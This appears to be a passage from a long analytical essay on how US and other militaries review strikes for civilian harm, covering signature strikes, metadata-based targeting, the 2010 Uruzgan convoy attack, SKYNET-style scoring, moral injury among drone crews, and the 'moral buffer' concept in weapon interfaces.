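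A review protects civilians only if the reviewer might refuse the request. Gersten, a deputy commander in the war against Islamic State, sometimes woke General Lloyd Austin, the head of Central Command, to ask for a limit of 15 civilian deaths. Austin told him to do what he thought best "100 times out of 100". Gersten took this as trust in his judgement. His superior's answer could also leave each man thinking the other had decided, since Gersten had Austin's authority and Austin had left the choice to Gersten.

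Approval rates cannot show whether such reviews were empty. Rumsfeld approved every strike sent to him, but he may have approved them automatically, or commanders may have sent him only their strongest cases. There is no figure for how many strikes officers cancelled or redesigned to avoid asking for approval. If there were many, the limit restrained officers even though Rumsfeld never refused a request.

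The Pentagon removed cut-off values from its doctrine in 2018. Howard said it had not found them "effective or useful". Garlasco also thought they had served little purpose, because nobody could trust the estimates, and he preferred a wider effort to plan for civilians, track harm and learn from it. Woods replied that he might have worried less about losing the limits if the military had been able to measure the harm it caused. The military still makes the estimates. According to a syllabus from the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2026), analysts qualify in a five-day course under a version of the instruction issued in July 2024. The instruction no longer gives officers a cut-off value to cite when approving a strike, though their rules of engagement may still determine when they have to ask for approval.

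## Signature strikes and the person as data (2008–2016)

Staff can usefully estimate civilian deaths only if they can tell who is a civilian. In the American drone campaign in Pakistan, which grew quickly from 2008, the CIA often killed men without knowing their names. MERIP's *Anatomy of the US Targeted Killing Policy* (2012) contrasts "personality strikes", which target known individuals, with signature strikes, which target unidentified people because their behaviour fits a profile of militants.

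### From a phone to a target

Much of the procedure is still secret, but officials' remarks and leaked files give an outline. An intelligence agency finds a phone, tracks its location and records which other phones it contacts. Drones film the places where it stops and the people who gather there. Over days or weeks, this information forms a "pattern of life", a record of someone's daily movements and contacts. Analysts compare the record with the habits of known militants and treat a close match as evidence of membership. That conclusion can be wrong even if every entry is accurate, because a phone that often calls a commander and is at his compound on Thursday nights could belong to his bodyguard or his brother-in-law.

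ProPublica's *How Does the U.S. Mark Unidentified Men in Pakistan and Yemen* collects what mostly anonymous officials told reporters about the signatures between 2008 and 2013. Some were strong evidence, such as strangers assembling a car bomb in a compound. Others were weaker, such as armed men getting into pickup trucks and heading for the Afghan border, in a region where many men carry guns. Cameron Munter, a former ambassador to Pakistan, gave the definition as "a male between the ages of 20 and 40". In Common Dreams' *Drone War Doctrine We Still Know Nothing About* (2013), he adds that one man's combatant is another man's "chump who went to a meeting".

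The best-known official statement on this kind of evidence came from Michael Hayden, who had run both the National Security Agency (NSA) and the CIA. In a debate in April 2014, his opponent quoted Stewart Baker, a former NSA lawyer, as saying that with enough metadata (records of who called whom, when and from where) "you don't really need content", according to Just Security's *Video Clip of Former Director of NSA and CIA*. Hayden agreed and said, "We kill people based on metadata." ABC News' *Ex-NSA Chief* (2014) gives his next sentence, which people seldom quote: "But that's not what we do with this metadata." He was reassuring Americans about their own phone records. His remark confirms that metadata contributed to killing, but he did not claim that it was ever the only evidence.

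Strikes on named people used metadata too. The Intercept's *Manhunting in the Hindu Kush* draws on leaked files from Haymaker, an American campaign in north-eastern Afghanistan. An October 2012 strike request gave the desired result as "Kill Qari Munib", an alleged Taliban subcommander. It required a match with signals intelligence, a video camera lock on him, and visual identification within 24 hours of the strike. It showed a confidence level between 9 and 10 on a scale of 1 to 10. Days later a drone crew killed a man after analysts had "correlated" his image with Munib's signals. NATO then announced that Afghan and coalition forces had killed Munib, but dated that operation four days after the drone strike, so it is unclear whom the drone killed.

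Bandura quotes a former drone operator who said that crews targeted phones in the hope that the right man was holding them. Someone other than the named target may have the phone, and in a signature strike there may be no right man at all. But the two kinds of strike overlapped. According to a former military official cited by Common Dreams, the CIA killed most of the men on its list without knowing they were there. The profiles evidently matched some real militants, but this isn't enough to determine how many other people they matched.

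### Men who counted as enemies

Over five months in 2012, Haymaker's 27 air strikes killed 155 people, all recorded by the military as "enemies killed in action". Only 19 of the 27 strikes hit their intended target. The files list the success rate as 70%, based on those 19 strikes, so the other deaths did not affect it. In the same period, 27 ground raids captured 61 people and killed two. Soldiers can ask a prisoner who he is, but after a strike the military has to identify the dead from a distance.

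The Intercept stresses that nearly nine in ten of the dead were not the intended targets. Jurecic (2015), in *What The Intercept Found in "The Drone Papers"*, objects that an unidentified combatant is not the same as a non-combatant. Men travelling in a commander's convoy are probably fighters, even if nobody knows their names. The correction is fair, but it relies on the disputed inference that being near a militant makes someone a militant. The Intercept's source, who worked on such missions, called attacking a man in a group "an even greater leap of faith".

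In 2012 the *New York Times* reported that the Obama administration "in effect counts all military-age males in a strike zone as combatants" unless intelligence proved them innocent after their deaths. ProPublica's *Dissecting Obama's Standard on Drone Strike Deaths* connects this practice with a claim in June 2011 by John Brennan, the president's counterterrorism adviser, that there had not been "a single collateral death" for nearly a year. CIA officials themselves complained about the method. The Intercept's *Media Outlets Continue to Describe Unknown Drone Victims as Militants* (2014) quotes one as saying that they "count the corpses and they're not really sure who they are".

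The White House denied in May 2013 that it deemed all military-aged males near a target to be combatants, according to Common Dreams' *Does New 'Drone Rulebook' Show Obama 'Overstated' Reform?* (2013). The denial could have been a correction of the *Times* or a change of policy. If the reported rule was in force, it distorted the consequences of the strikes. Whenever the profile led to the death of an innocent man of military age, the records would count him as a militant, so nobody would have a reason to doubt the profile.

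### A profile that is 99% right

Bandura calls signature strikes "death by profiling" and warns that profiles tend to produce false positives, meaning they flag the wrong people. Even a very accurate profile can do this if militants are rare.

Suppose a region has a million adults, of whom 1,000 are militants. A profile flags 99% of the militants and clears 99% of everyone else.

| | Flagged | Cleared |
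|---|---|---|
| 1,000 militants | 990 | 10 |
| 999,000 others | 9,990 | 989,010 |

The profile flags 10,980 people, and only 990 of them, or 9%, are militants. The general formula for the share of flagged people who are militants is:

> share = (hit rate × base rate) ÷ (hit rate × base rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − base rate))

The base rate, the share of militants in the population, is 0.001 here. An officer who hears that the profile is "99% right" may assume that a flagged man is 99% likely to be a militant. That would be true only if half of the people screened were militants.

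Defenders of signature strikes can use the same arithmetic. Nobody was firing missiles at everyone a profile flagged across a region. If analysts look only at an isolated camp where half the men are militants, the profile is as reliable as its stated accuracy suggests. Analysts can also add a second check. If it were equally accurate and independent of the first, it would leave about 980 militants and 100 others, so about nine in ten of those still flagged would be militants. In the 2016 PBS News Hour interview *The privacy vs. security battle reignited*, Hayden defended his claim that the intelligence for signature strikes always had "multiple threads" and was "near encyclopedic", but admitted mistakes, including killing the wrong one-legged man.

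Several lines of evidence help only if their errors are independent. A driver who takes a commander to meetings will match the profile by his location, his calls and video footage of him, all because of his job. Similarly, three analysts who have each heard that a convoy is hostile are not judging it independently.

### Four hours above Uruzgan

On 21 February 2010, American special forces and Afghan troops landed near the village of Khod in Uruzgan, a province of central Afghanistan, to look for a Taliban bomb factory. Intercepted radio messages suggested that fighters were gathering to attack them. A few miles to the north, three vehicles were carrying more than 30 civilians. Holder (2021) writes in *The Compliance Trap and the Protection of Civilians* that they were Hazaras, a minority the Taliban had persecuted, and were travelling together at night for safety.

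The officers involved treated the attack as self-defence, so it was not a CIA-style signature strike. But they judged unknown people by their age, sex and movements. Cloud, Moore and Welsh (2011) published much of the officers' conversation in *Transcripts of U.S. drone attack* after a freedom-of-information request.

A Predator drone crew in Nevada watched the vehicles, while image analysts in Florida watched the same video and typed messages to the crew. The pilot radioed information to an air controller beside the ground commander in Khod. Before the crew started watching, the controller had said that the vehicles were "bad" and that "we're gonna have to work on trying to get enough to engage".

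In Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (3)*, the geographer Derek Gregory follows the crew's words minute by minute. His account and Holder's show how the labels changed:

| Local time | Words for the people in the vehicles | Occasion |
|---|---|---|
| Before 05:34 | "individuals", "passengers", "guys" | The crew's first descriptions |
| 05:34 | "MAM", for military-age male | Analysts report a possible weapon |
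| 05:37 | "at least one child" | Analysts' message, which the crew disputes |
| 05:38 | "two possible children" | The pilot's report to the controller |
| 05:41 | "human shields" | The crew thinks it sees a scuffle |
| 07:38 | "21 MAMs", "two possible children" | The vehicles have stopped for repairs |
| 07:39 | "adolescents", "early teens" | The controller has asked about ages |

At 07:40 the controller remarked that a 12- or 13-year-old with a weapon "is just as dangerous". Holder points out that nothing on the ground had changed in those two minutes. The analysts contributed to the crew's self-deception by introducing "MAM" and later accepting "adolescents". But when the analysts reported that the vehicles were leaving the area, the crew did not pass this on.

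The age range covered by the label "military-age male" varied. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Targeted Killings and Signature Strikes* says that military doctrine does not define the term, and describes biometric scans of "fighting-age males" from 15 to 70. The controller later told investigators that a military-age male could be as young as 13.

At about 08:20 Colonel Gus Benton, a special forces commander at Bagram airfield, pressed for a strike. He later justified it by citing the vehicles' "pattern of life", although he had not looked at a map and wrongly thought they were still approaching Khod. A military lawyer at Kandahar saw no sign of hostile intent in the video, and officers there decided to have helicopters stop the vehicles so that troops could search them. The ground commander did not know this. Two other helicopters attacked on his authority at 08:46.

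Within six minutes someone reported seeing women. Dead Wild Roses' *5000 Dollars and One Goat* (2015) reproduces the exchange, in which the crew speaks of "women and children" and the sensor operator says that one child looks "younger than an adolescent to me". U.S. Forces Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010) reported up to 23 dead and 12 injured. Major General Timothy McHale, who led the investigation, found that the drone crew had "ignored or downplayed" information that the convoy was not an attacking force. He also recommended banning the term "MAM" because it implied that all adult males were combatants. Senior special forces officers objected, but General Stanley McChrystal, the commander in Afghanistan, agreed with McHale. The journalist Nick Turse found the term still in use in 2013.

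*The centrality of militarised drone operators in militarised drone operations*, a later article by Holder, warns against concluding that the crew's words caused the deaths, because the transcript contains only what the crew said and heard. The ground commander was also relying on intercepted messages and on reports that women and children were leaving nearby villages, which he took as a sign of a coming attack. A second investigation concluded that McHale had overstated the crew's part. The transcript is good evidence of how the crew dealt with doubts, but weaker evidence of why the commander gave the order.

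### Animals, objects and files

In 2006 the psychologist Nick Haslam distinguished two forms of dehumanization. One likens people to animals by denying them qualities such as reason, self-control and civility, and it tends to come with disgust or contempt. The other likens them to objects or machines by denying them warmth, emotion and individuality, and it tends to come with indifference.

Neither form describes the Uruzgan crew very well. They mocked the passengers' clothes as "man dresses", and the pilot hoped the passengers would drown while crossing a river, so the crew were not indifferent. They also saw the passengers as people with plans and beliefs, though they got those wrong. When they saw no rifles, they assumed the men were cleverly hiding them, and when the passengers stopped to pray, they took it as a sign of the Taliban. Prejudice and an early conviction that the passengers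 were enemies explain most of what the crew said. The phrase "21 MAMs" comes closer to Haslam's second form, since it turns 21 people into identical units.

The crew's anger at the analysts is more revealing. "Why didn't he say possible child?" the pilot complained. The complaint makes sense only if a child in the vehicles would have been a reason to hold back. The crew still held their standards, but changing the label kept those standards from restraining them. That fits moral disengagement better than plain ignorance, although Holder does not think anyone knowingly misdescribed a child in order to kill.

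The Munib request is a different case, because a file can reduce a man to signals, coordinates and a confidence bar whatever its author feels about him. A hospital chart also reduces a patient to numbers, and the doctor who reads it can still care about the patient. Reduction to data therefore becomes dehumanization in Bandura's sense only when someone using the file stops thinking of the person as human.

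The file still matters morally. Talbert and Wolfendale argue that an act can express disregard for its victims even if the person doing it sincerely believes it is permissible, and that an institution can build such disregard into its practices. A success rate that counts only the intended target is an example. An analyst could grieve for the dead while filling in that table, but it would still exclude them as irrelevant, and the next officer, who sees only the 70%, would find it easier to forget them.

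As some people argue, long surveillance may lead some drone crews to sympathize with the people they watch, but it does not guarantee sympathy. A crew that follows a man for weeks may see him play with his children, and Bandura thinks that seeing victims close up explains much of the later distress among drone crews. The Uruzgan crew watched people pray, push their vehicles uphill and mend a broken one. One crew member remarked that anyone living in Afghanistan pretty much had to know how to fix a vehicle. But their task was to find weapons, and they interpreted nearly everything else they saw in light of it. Intimate details of a person's life can also be added to a file like any other data. The Intercept's *A Visual Glossary* describes a timeline on Bilal el-Berjawi, whom intelligence agencies had watched for years. A drone strike killed him after he called his wife, who had just given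 birth in a London hospital.

### From a profile to a score

None of the practices described so far needed machine learning. People were already treating phones as stand-ins for their owners, taking contacts as evidence of membership, and rating their certainty out of ten. At Uruzgan, they also defined a category by age and sex and argued about who belonged in it.

The NSA was already experimenting with a more automatic method. Slides from 2012, which the former contractor Edward Snowden leaked, describe SKYNET, a program that searched the phone records of about 55 million people in Pakistan for al-Qaeda couriers. It learned from the travel and calling habits of a handful of known couriers and scored everyone else by their resemblance to them. In one test the program missed half the couriers and wrongly flagged 0.18% of other people, which would be about 99,000 people in a population of 55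 million. A refined version cut the rate to 0.008%, or about 4,400 people. There is no public evidence that anyone ordered a strike because of a SKYNET score, and analysts may have used the scores only to decide whom to watch.

Scoring everyone lowers the base rate, the share of militants among the people examined. A human analyst usually starts with a reason to suspect somebody, such as a tip or a visit to a known compound, and so looks at a group in which militants are fairly common. A program can start with a whole population, in which they are very rare, and propose people nobody had suspected. Scoring also makes the standard of suspicion an adjustable cut-off. Lowering it immediately produces more names without anyone having to argue for each one, which is why the choice of cut-off became so important in later accounts of Lavender, an Israeli system that scored people in Gaza.

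Engineers can measure how often a score is wrong if they know who the real militants are. Nobody could have done this for the crew's hunches in the Uruzgan transcript, but the crew had to put its reasons into words, and the analysts in Florida could dispute them. A bare score gives a reviewer less to dispute. SKYNET gave one of its highest scores to Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad, whose work involved travelling to meet and interview militants.

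## Moral injury among drone crews (from 2011)

In December 2011 the *New York Times* reported a survey in which nearly half of the US Air Force's drone operators described high levels of stress. They worked on bases inside the United States, thousands of miles from combat, and some critics had expected killing by remote control to feel like a video game. The finding made drone crews a test case for Bandura's theory. If the operators had switched off their self-condemnation, such widespread stress was hard to explain, unless it had little to do with conscience.

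### Moral injury and post-traumatic stress

Moral injury is lasting guilt, shame or sense of betrayal after doing, witnessing or failing to prevent what one believes is wrong. The psychiatrist Jonathan Shay introduced the term in the 1990s because he thought post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) did not explain what had happened to the Vietnam veterans he treated. *Conscientious Centaurs* (Alexander, 2025) compares the main definitions. Shay meant that someone in legitimate authority had betrayed what is right. Later researchers, led by the psychologist Brett Litz, widened the definition to include a person's own acts, acts they failed to prevent and acts they only learned about.

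Moral injury, unlike PTSD, is not a psychiatric diagnosis. Both can involve guilt, shame and loss of trust. But PTSD typically follows mortal danger, and its signs include flashbacks and being easily startled, while moral injury brings regret and alienation from other people. Moral injury can also follow an act that broke no rule. As *The role of measurement in moral injury care* explains, veterans of an operation that killed civilians may feel they did wrong even if they obeyed the rules of engagement.

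*Application of unmanned aerial vehicles in modern battlefields* (Xue, Sun and colleagues, 2026), written by staff of Chinese military hospitals, says that drone operators often fall outside the PTSD diagnosis because nobody threatens their lives. That seems too strict, since the current American diagnostic manual also counts repeated exposure to gruesome details through a screen if it is part of the person's job.

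Researchers usually measure PTSD symptoms in drone crews with a checklist of 17 questions about the past month, each scored from 1 to 5. One method adds up the scores and treats 50 or more as high risk. Another requires at least one intrusive symptom, such as disturbing memories, three symptoms of avoidance and two of arousal, such as poor sleep. None of the questions is about whether the person thinks he did wrong, so a sensor operator who is ashamed of a strike but sleeps well can look healthy on the checklist. An operator who is exhausted by night shifts can also look ill on it. The Moral Injury Events Scale does cover wrongdoing, with nine items on a person's own violations of his values, wrongs he saw others commit, and betrayal by people he trusted.

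### What the surveys found

*Psychological Dimensions of Drone Warfare* (Hijazi, Ferguson et al., 2017) reviewed the early Air Force surveys for a task force of American psychologists. About 20% of drone operators had clinically significant distress, compared with 11% of airmen in non-combat jobs. About 5% had serious PTSD symptoms, compared with 2%. Most operators blamed long hours, rotating shifts, too few staff and difficulty combining the work with family life. They did not rate killing, or constant images of death, as a main cause of their distress.

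Chappelle, Goodman and colleagues (2014), in *An analysis of post-traumatic stress symptoms*, surveyed 1,084 pilots, sensor operators and intelligence coordinators who worked with Predator and Reaper drones. Forty-seven (4.3%) had the pattern of symptoms that counts as PTSD, though fewer than 2% scored 50 or more. Other researchers had put the rate among troops returning from deployment at 10–18%. Crew members with more than two years in the job were about 2.6 times as likely as newer ones to have the pattern, and those who worked more than 50 hours a week were about 2.4 times as likely as those who worked less. More time in the job means seeing more deaths on screen but also more disrupted sleep, and the survey had no questions about what crew members had seen. Nearly a third of the people without the PTSD pattern had trouble sleeping, which their shifts alone might explain.

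Jean Otto and Bryant Webber used medical records instead. They compared all 709 of the Air Force's drone pilots with 5,256 pilots of crewed aircraft who served between 2003 and 2011, according to *Pilots Show Similar Mental Health Outcomes no Matter What Type of Aircraft* (Psychiatric News, 2013). After adjustment, the two groups had similar rates of 12 mental health outcomes. Before adjustment, 8.2% of drone pilots and 6% of the others had a recorded problem, according to *Eye in the sky*. The yearly rate of PTSD was 0.9 cases per 1,000 drone pilots and 0.7 per 1,000 of the others, but only three drone pilots had the diagnosis, too few for a useful comparison. Otto had expected the drone pilots to do worse. In remarks reprinted in Kelly's *Stress Disorders and Drone Pilots*, she said that drone pilots "witness the carnage", whereas pilots of crewed aircraft leave as soon as they can.

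Medical records miss people who never ask for help, and pilots have a reason not to ask, since they can lose permission to fly if they are diagnosed with a mental health condition. This may partly explain why fewer than 1% of drone operators had a recorded PTSD diagnosis, while 4.3% reported the symptoms anonymously.

Results from other forces also vary. In *The contribution of personal and seniority variables* (2016), Gal, Shelef and colleagues surveyed 41 Israeli drone operators, most of whom had watched battlefield scenes. The operators' average depression and anxiety scores were below the levels that suggest a disorder. Xue and colleagues cite a US Army study in which 8.2% of drone operators developed PTSD within 24 months.

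None of these figures measures moral injury. In *A Model of Moral Injury Antecedents in U.S. Air Force RPA Personnel*, Colon Rivera, Tett and colleagues (2026) measured it in about 370 people, using the Moral Injury Events Scale and a questionnaire about what they had witnessed remotely. Events that involved non-combatants, or for which people felt responsible, were most strongly linked to moral injury. People who reported more support from leaders also reported feeling less betrayed. These are correlations between self-reports, and people who already feel guilty may remember more events as their responsibility. The researchers also suggest that people with the most morally injurious experiences may be more likely to leave, in which case a survey of serving staff would miss them.

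Analysts can be affected too. Ogle's *Remote combat readiness and resiliency* describes a 2018 study of US Air Force intelligence staff in which people who had seen more graphic events reported more symptoms of both traumatic stress and moral injury.

### The exchange between Bandura and Lee

In his 2017 article on drones, Bandura wrote that the crews' distress was probably a reaction to the people they saw die. He rejected the Air Force's view that heavy workloads had caused it. In his account, crews switch their moral control off for a shift and on again for their families, and this daily switching is itself a strain. He wrote that killing combatants did not trouble them when they felt justified, but that close-up video of dead women and children haunted them. He acknowledged that secrecy left little information about what crews thought. He inferred the switching mainly from the fact that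 the same people killed at work and led ordinary lives at home.

Peter Lee, who taught politics and ethics at the University of Portsmouth, told The Psychologist that he had spent several weeks in 2016 observing two British Reaper squadrons, one in Nevada and one in England. On his second day in Nevada, he stood behind a crew during two strikes, one of which killed one person and the other six.

*Drone crews and moral engagement* (Lee, 2017) drew on interviews with 72 people in the British Reaper community. British crews had worked for several years under a rule of no expected civilian casualties, and they regularly refused shots that might have killed civilians. Sometimes this left friendly soldiers under sniper fire while the crew watched, unable to help. Lee argued that crews in this position suffer because they stay morally engaged, and he took the appearance of trauma among drone operators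 as a sign of that engagement. One pilot told him about watching a man for weeks as he played with his children and helped his wife, and then seeing the family's grief when someone brought them his body. Lee also defended some comparisons that Bandura would call advantageous, such as a sensor operator's description of Islamic State as "the easiest enemy I will ever fight against" because its members murdered gay men and enslaved Yazidi women.

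In *Moral disengagement revisited*, Bandura (2017) replied that Lee had misunderstood him. He repeated that soldiers are engaged in the mission but disengaged in the killing, and added that this lets them do horrific things without being emotionally devastated. He agreed that the British rule could create a painful dilemma, because leaving soldiers under fire violates the army's ethos and bombing near civilians violates the rules of just war. Either choice can cause guilt. Bandura thought the sensor operator had dehumanized the enemy.

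Bandura concedes much of Lee's point in his remarks about the dilemma, because a crew can feel guilty about either choice only if both standards are still active. Bandura's reading of the sensor operator is also doubtful. The operator was condemning people for what they had done, and nobody condemns an animal in that way. His remark is closer to moral justification, and it may have been a sincere moral judgement.

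Lee's emphasis on powerlessness has some support from outside the drone community. *Risk Factors for Moral Injury Among Canadian Armed Forces Personnel* analyses a 2018 survey of 2,941 people. Of the stressful experiences that deployed personnel reported, feeling responsible for an ally's death and being unable to respond to a threat were the strongest predictors of moral injury. But people can be distressed by helplessness without feeling guilty. Lee (2019), in *Reaper Distance Paradox and Remote Air Operations*, quotes a sensor operator who watched a prisoner being beheaded and could do nothing to stop it. His distress may have been horror or pity rather than self-blame.

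### What distress can prove

Crew members who blame themselves for a strike cannot have disengaged completely. But lasting guilt can follow from several kinds of experience, which differ mainly in what the person felt at the time of the strike.

| History | During the strike | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Engaged throughout | Unease, careful checking, willingness to refuse | Guilt if he concludes that he did wrong |
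| Partly disengaged | Concern for some victims and not others | Guilt about the victims he cared about |
| Tried to disengage and failed | Excuses that he does not quite believe | Guilt that starts early and persists |
| Disengaged for a time | Calm or pride | Guilt after a delay |

Crew members' accounts include examples of most of these. One man who had killed from both crewed aircraft and the Reaper told Lee that his mouth went dry and he felt sick before firing from either. Campo (2015), in *Distance in War*, reports interviews with more than 100 American crew members who had killed. One still asked himself what he had done, and coped by telling himself that eliminating threats was part of the job, which sounds like an excuse that had only partly worked. Another said, "I was proud and excited at first. After a couple days it wore off". He did not feel guilty, but he would have preferred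 not to kill again.

Campo found that 94% of crew members had some psychological response to their first kill, and used this to argue that they don't experience war as a video game. The figure supports this argument well, but it is weaker evidence of moral engagement because it includes pride and satisfaction. About three-quarters reported an emotional response, and only about a third reported a negative one. The finding that 84% said they were mentally engaged in combat is also weaker evidence of moral engagement, since someone can concentrate hard on killing without any moral doubt.

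Partial disengagement is especially hard to recognize. Bandura treats crews' calm about dead combatants and distress about dead civilians as a sign that they disengage selectively. But Dahl and Waltzer's objection applies here too, since a crew member may sincerely believe that killing combatants is permissible. If calm shows that a crew has disengaged and distress shows that it has re-engaged, no feeling a crew reports could count as evidence against Bandura's account.

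The crews' conduct is better evidence. Twenty-two of Campo's interviewees described cases in which superiors directed them to strike, but they held back because something did not feel right and waited until they understood the situation better. They believed that striking at once would almost certainly have hurt civilians. These accounts make the interviewees look good, and Campo does not count the times when crews had doubts and fired anyway. Still, together with the refusals Lee describes, they are hard to explain if crews routinely set aside their moral judgment during a shift. Some crews do something close to that, as the Uruzgan crew did when it played down reports of children.

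About 4% of Campo's interviewees disliked killing so much that they took steps to avoid it, and half of them hid their reasons from colleagues and superiors. Such people may be missing from other studies, since just over half of the crew members whom Chappelle and colleagues approached did not take part. Campo was an Air Force officer, so crew members may have been careful about what they told him. DefenseScoop's *Annual defense policy bill calls for psychological study on drone operators, analysts* (2025) notes that operators may hide problems if they fear for their jobs. Former crew members who speak publicly, by contrast, are likely to be more troubled than most, because people who are at peace with their work have less reason to speak to a journalist.

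Researchers can also err by treating every sign of distress as moral. A pilot who complains about his shifts may be avoiding a more painful subject, but he may just be tired. Bandura set aside the crews' own explanation of their stress without evidence that it was wrong.

### Why drone crews might be at particular risk

In *Drones, Risk, and Moral Injury*, Enemark relies on argument rather than data on how often moral injury occurs. He gives three reasons to expect it in drone crews. First, soldiers have traditionally felt entitled to kill partly because they risk being killed, and drone crews take no such risk. Second, drone crews go home every day to a world in which killing is wrong. Third, they watch the ordinary life of the person they are about to kill on camera, and then watch him die. Enemark expects the risk of moral injury to be greater in targeted killings than in strikes that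 protect soldiers under fire. One of his examples is Brandon Bryant, a former American sensor operator, who used the words "cowardly murder" to describe a strike in which his crew waited for five men carrying explosives to fall asleep and then killed them.

Campo's interviews partly support the distinction between the two kinds of strike. Crew members in his study had their strongest emotional responses to the safety of friendly ground troops, and many took comfort in having protected them. Hijazi and colleagues point out that the daily journey home may protect crews as well as strain them, since long separation from family is a major source of stress for deployed soldiers. Video does not always make the victim seem more human, as the case of the crew above Uruzgan shows.

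If Enemark is right, drone strikes put the crews who carry them out at risk, which gives governments another reason for restraint. It would be odd to rely on that reason alone, however, because a government could reduce the risk by showing its crews less of the people they kill.

### Analysts who never see the victim

An analyst who approves a machine recommendation may have a location, a score and a few lines of evidence, but no video of the target's life. If another office assesses the strike, the analyst may never see the results. Going by the drone studies, these analysts should therefore feel less distress than drone crews. Low distress would not show that they had morally disengaged, since they might not know what harm they had done, and some may have judged their strikes carefully and have nothing to regret.

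A second prediction follows from the link between felt responsibility and moral injury. If machine recommendations act as a moral buffer, making people feel less responsible for their acts, then analysts who use them should report less moral injury than analysts who choose targets themselves. An army might welcome that as an improvement in staff health. To test whether the software was the cause, researchers would have to compare analysts who saw the same amount of the victims' lives and deaths. Software use does not determine how much analysts see, since staff officers chose targets they never watched long before software made recommendations, and a command that uses such software can still show its analysts the video.

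Targeting staff sometimes learn about the victims in other ways. In +972 Magazine's *‘We killed a little boy, but it was within the rules’*, a former member of Israeli intelligence called Dana describes how, before the war that began in October 2023, she confirmed a five-year-old boy's death by listening to a phone call in which a woman said he was dead. If a command stops such checks to save time, its analysts lose that way of learning about the consequences, whether or not a machine proposed the target.

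Analysts may also find out years later, from a news report or a photograph, whom a strike killed. Litz's definition includes learning about a wrong, so moral injury could begin then. Delayed guilt could mean that disengagement had worn off or that the analyst had only just learned the facts. To tell which, researchers would need to know what the analyst knew at the time of the strike.

Evidence from Israel since 2023 is mostly about soldiers who fought on the ground. A psychologist quoted in Ynetnews' *Haunted by guilt and betrayal* says that people who go into combat wanting revenge do things they may later see differently. This is consistent with moral disengagement that wears off, although anger can also temporarily change what a person believes is right. Shomrim's *The Heavy Mental Toll* reports that half of those who have fought since 7 October are at risk of moral injury. Neither article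 gives a rate for targeting staff. Officers who used Lavender have described their work to journalists, but there are too few of them to estimate a rate.

American forces are preparing for moral injury linked to AI, though they have not yet measured it. *Why moral injury could be a signature wound of the AI battlefield* (Campbell, 2026) reports that Army chaplains expect new cases as AI reaches the battlefield. Theorists disagree about whether to expect more cases. Alexander quotes the defence analyst Paul Scharre, who writes that fewer soldiers would presumably suffer moral injury if autonomous weapons did the killing. Alexander replies that operators may feel responsible for a machine they deploy, much as a commander feels responsible for troops he cannot control once they are deployed. He offers no measurements, but his argument should apply even more strongly to decision-support systems,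 because an officer approves each target.

Better evidence may come from a study that Congress ordered in the defence act for 2026 (Army Times, *DOD ordered to study mental health impacts among military drone pilots*, 2026). According to DefenseScoop, it covers moral injury and includes troops and civilians who analyse combat imagery or make targeting assessments. The Pentagon must send Congress the unclassified results within a year of the act's signing, so they are due around the end of 2026. One drone researcher told DefenseScoop that the study would mostly look back at the remote strikes of the war on terror. It can test either prediction only if it also separates analysts who watched strikes from those who only approved them, and records who worked from machine recommendations.

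## Trust in the machine's neutrality (2004–2023)

The idea of a moral buffer comes from Mary Cummings, an engineer and former US Navy fighter pilot who was designing screens for controlling the Tactical Tomahawk cruise missile. A controller could use a mouse to send the missile to a new target in mid-flight, and might have minutes to do so. Planners of older missiles had months to choose a target and could not change it after launch.

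### Screens, distance and a cartoon dog

Cummings (2003), in *Ethical and social issues in the design of weapon control computer interfaces*, used this missile as her case study. A prototype she describes elsewhere has two screens, one with a map of every missile and target. The controller mostly watches, and redirects a missile when the fighting changes. Cummings feared that a user-friendly design would make controllers feel less responsible, and so decide faster and think less about the consequences. In *Creating moral buffers in weapon control interface design* (2004), she extended the argument to weapons that need a person only when their goal changes, and to swarms, where people are even further from each decision.

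Cummings (2006) gave the fullest version two years later in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*. She described a moral buffer as an artifact or process, such as a computer interface or an automated recommendation, that lets people distance themselves from their actions. She called it related to Bandura's moral disengagement but distinct from it. The buffer is part of a person's surroundings, whereas disengagement happens in the person, so someone can work with a buffer and stay morally engaged.

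Cummings thought interfaces create distance partly by keeping the victim out of sight. They can also make the work feel harmless. Her example was a real missile-planning program, based on Microsoft Excel, whose help feature was a cheerful cartoon dog. People also tend to treat a complicated computer as if it acted on its own. Airline pilots ask of their automation, "What is it doing?", and in one set of interviews, 29 computer science students held computers at least partly responsible for computer errors. Cummings suggested that a computer can become another member of a group, so people shift responsibility onto it as well as onto their colleagues. In Bandura's terms, that combines diffusion of responsibility with displacement.

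Her best illustration is APACHE, a hospital scoring system that helps doctors judge when treatment has become futile. A doctor who ends life support after consulting it might say that the computer made the decision. Its designers meant it only for consultation. Cummings pointed out that overworked staff could come to follow it by default because its recommendations had been consistently accurate, so on this account a more accurate system creates a stronger buffer.

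Cummings relied mostly on concepts and other people's research and did not test whether an interface changes how responsible its users feel. Some of her evidence is weaker than it looks. She cited Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which 35% of participants refused to keep shocking a man in another room and 70% refused when they could see him. But the 70% comes from a version in which participants also had to force the man's hand onto a metal plate. When he was merely in the same room, 60% refused. She also cited the military psychologist Dave Grossman's claim that soldiers almost never refuse to fire from a distance, which is hard to reconcile with later accounts from drone crews who told Campo and Lee that they had held back.

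The accidents she described can be explained more simply by poor information and too little time, without supposing that anyone felt excused. In 1988 the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner that was climbing away from the ship. The sailors believed the plane was diving at them because their display did not show how its altitude was changing, and they had to work it out in their heads. In 2003 American Patriot missile batteries shot down two allied aircraft, killing three people. The operators had ten seconds to veto the computer's choice.

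Cummings claimed that computer advice makes people feel less accountable. The closest thing to a test of this was a 2000 experiment by Linda Skitka and colleagues, who told some participants in a flight simulator that they would have to justify their performance. Those participants missed fewer problems and followed fewer wrong instructions from the computer. The experiment showed that feeling accountable makes people check more carefully, but it did not test whether computer advice reduces that feeling.

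### Numbers as a defence

A calculation can also make a decision easier by seeming impartial. An officer who would hesitate to pick a man to kill on her own judgement or a colleague's might approve him when he appears near the top of a ranked list, because nobody's grudge or ambition seems to have put him there. Israeli officers later praised their software in similar terms, calling it cold or statistical.

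This habit is older than computers. In *The Limits of Data*, Nguyen (2024) observes that people treat cost-benefit analysis as objective and therefore beyond challenge, although it favours whatever is easy to measure. Showing that a new overpass will speed up traffic is fairly simple, but many of its other effects are much harder to measure.

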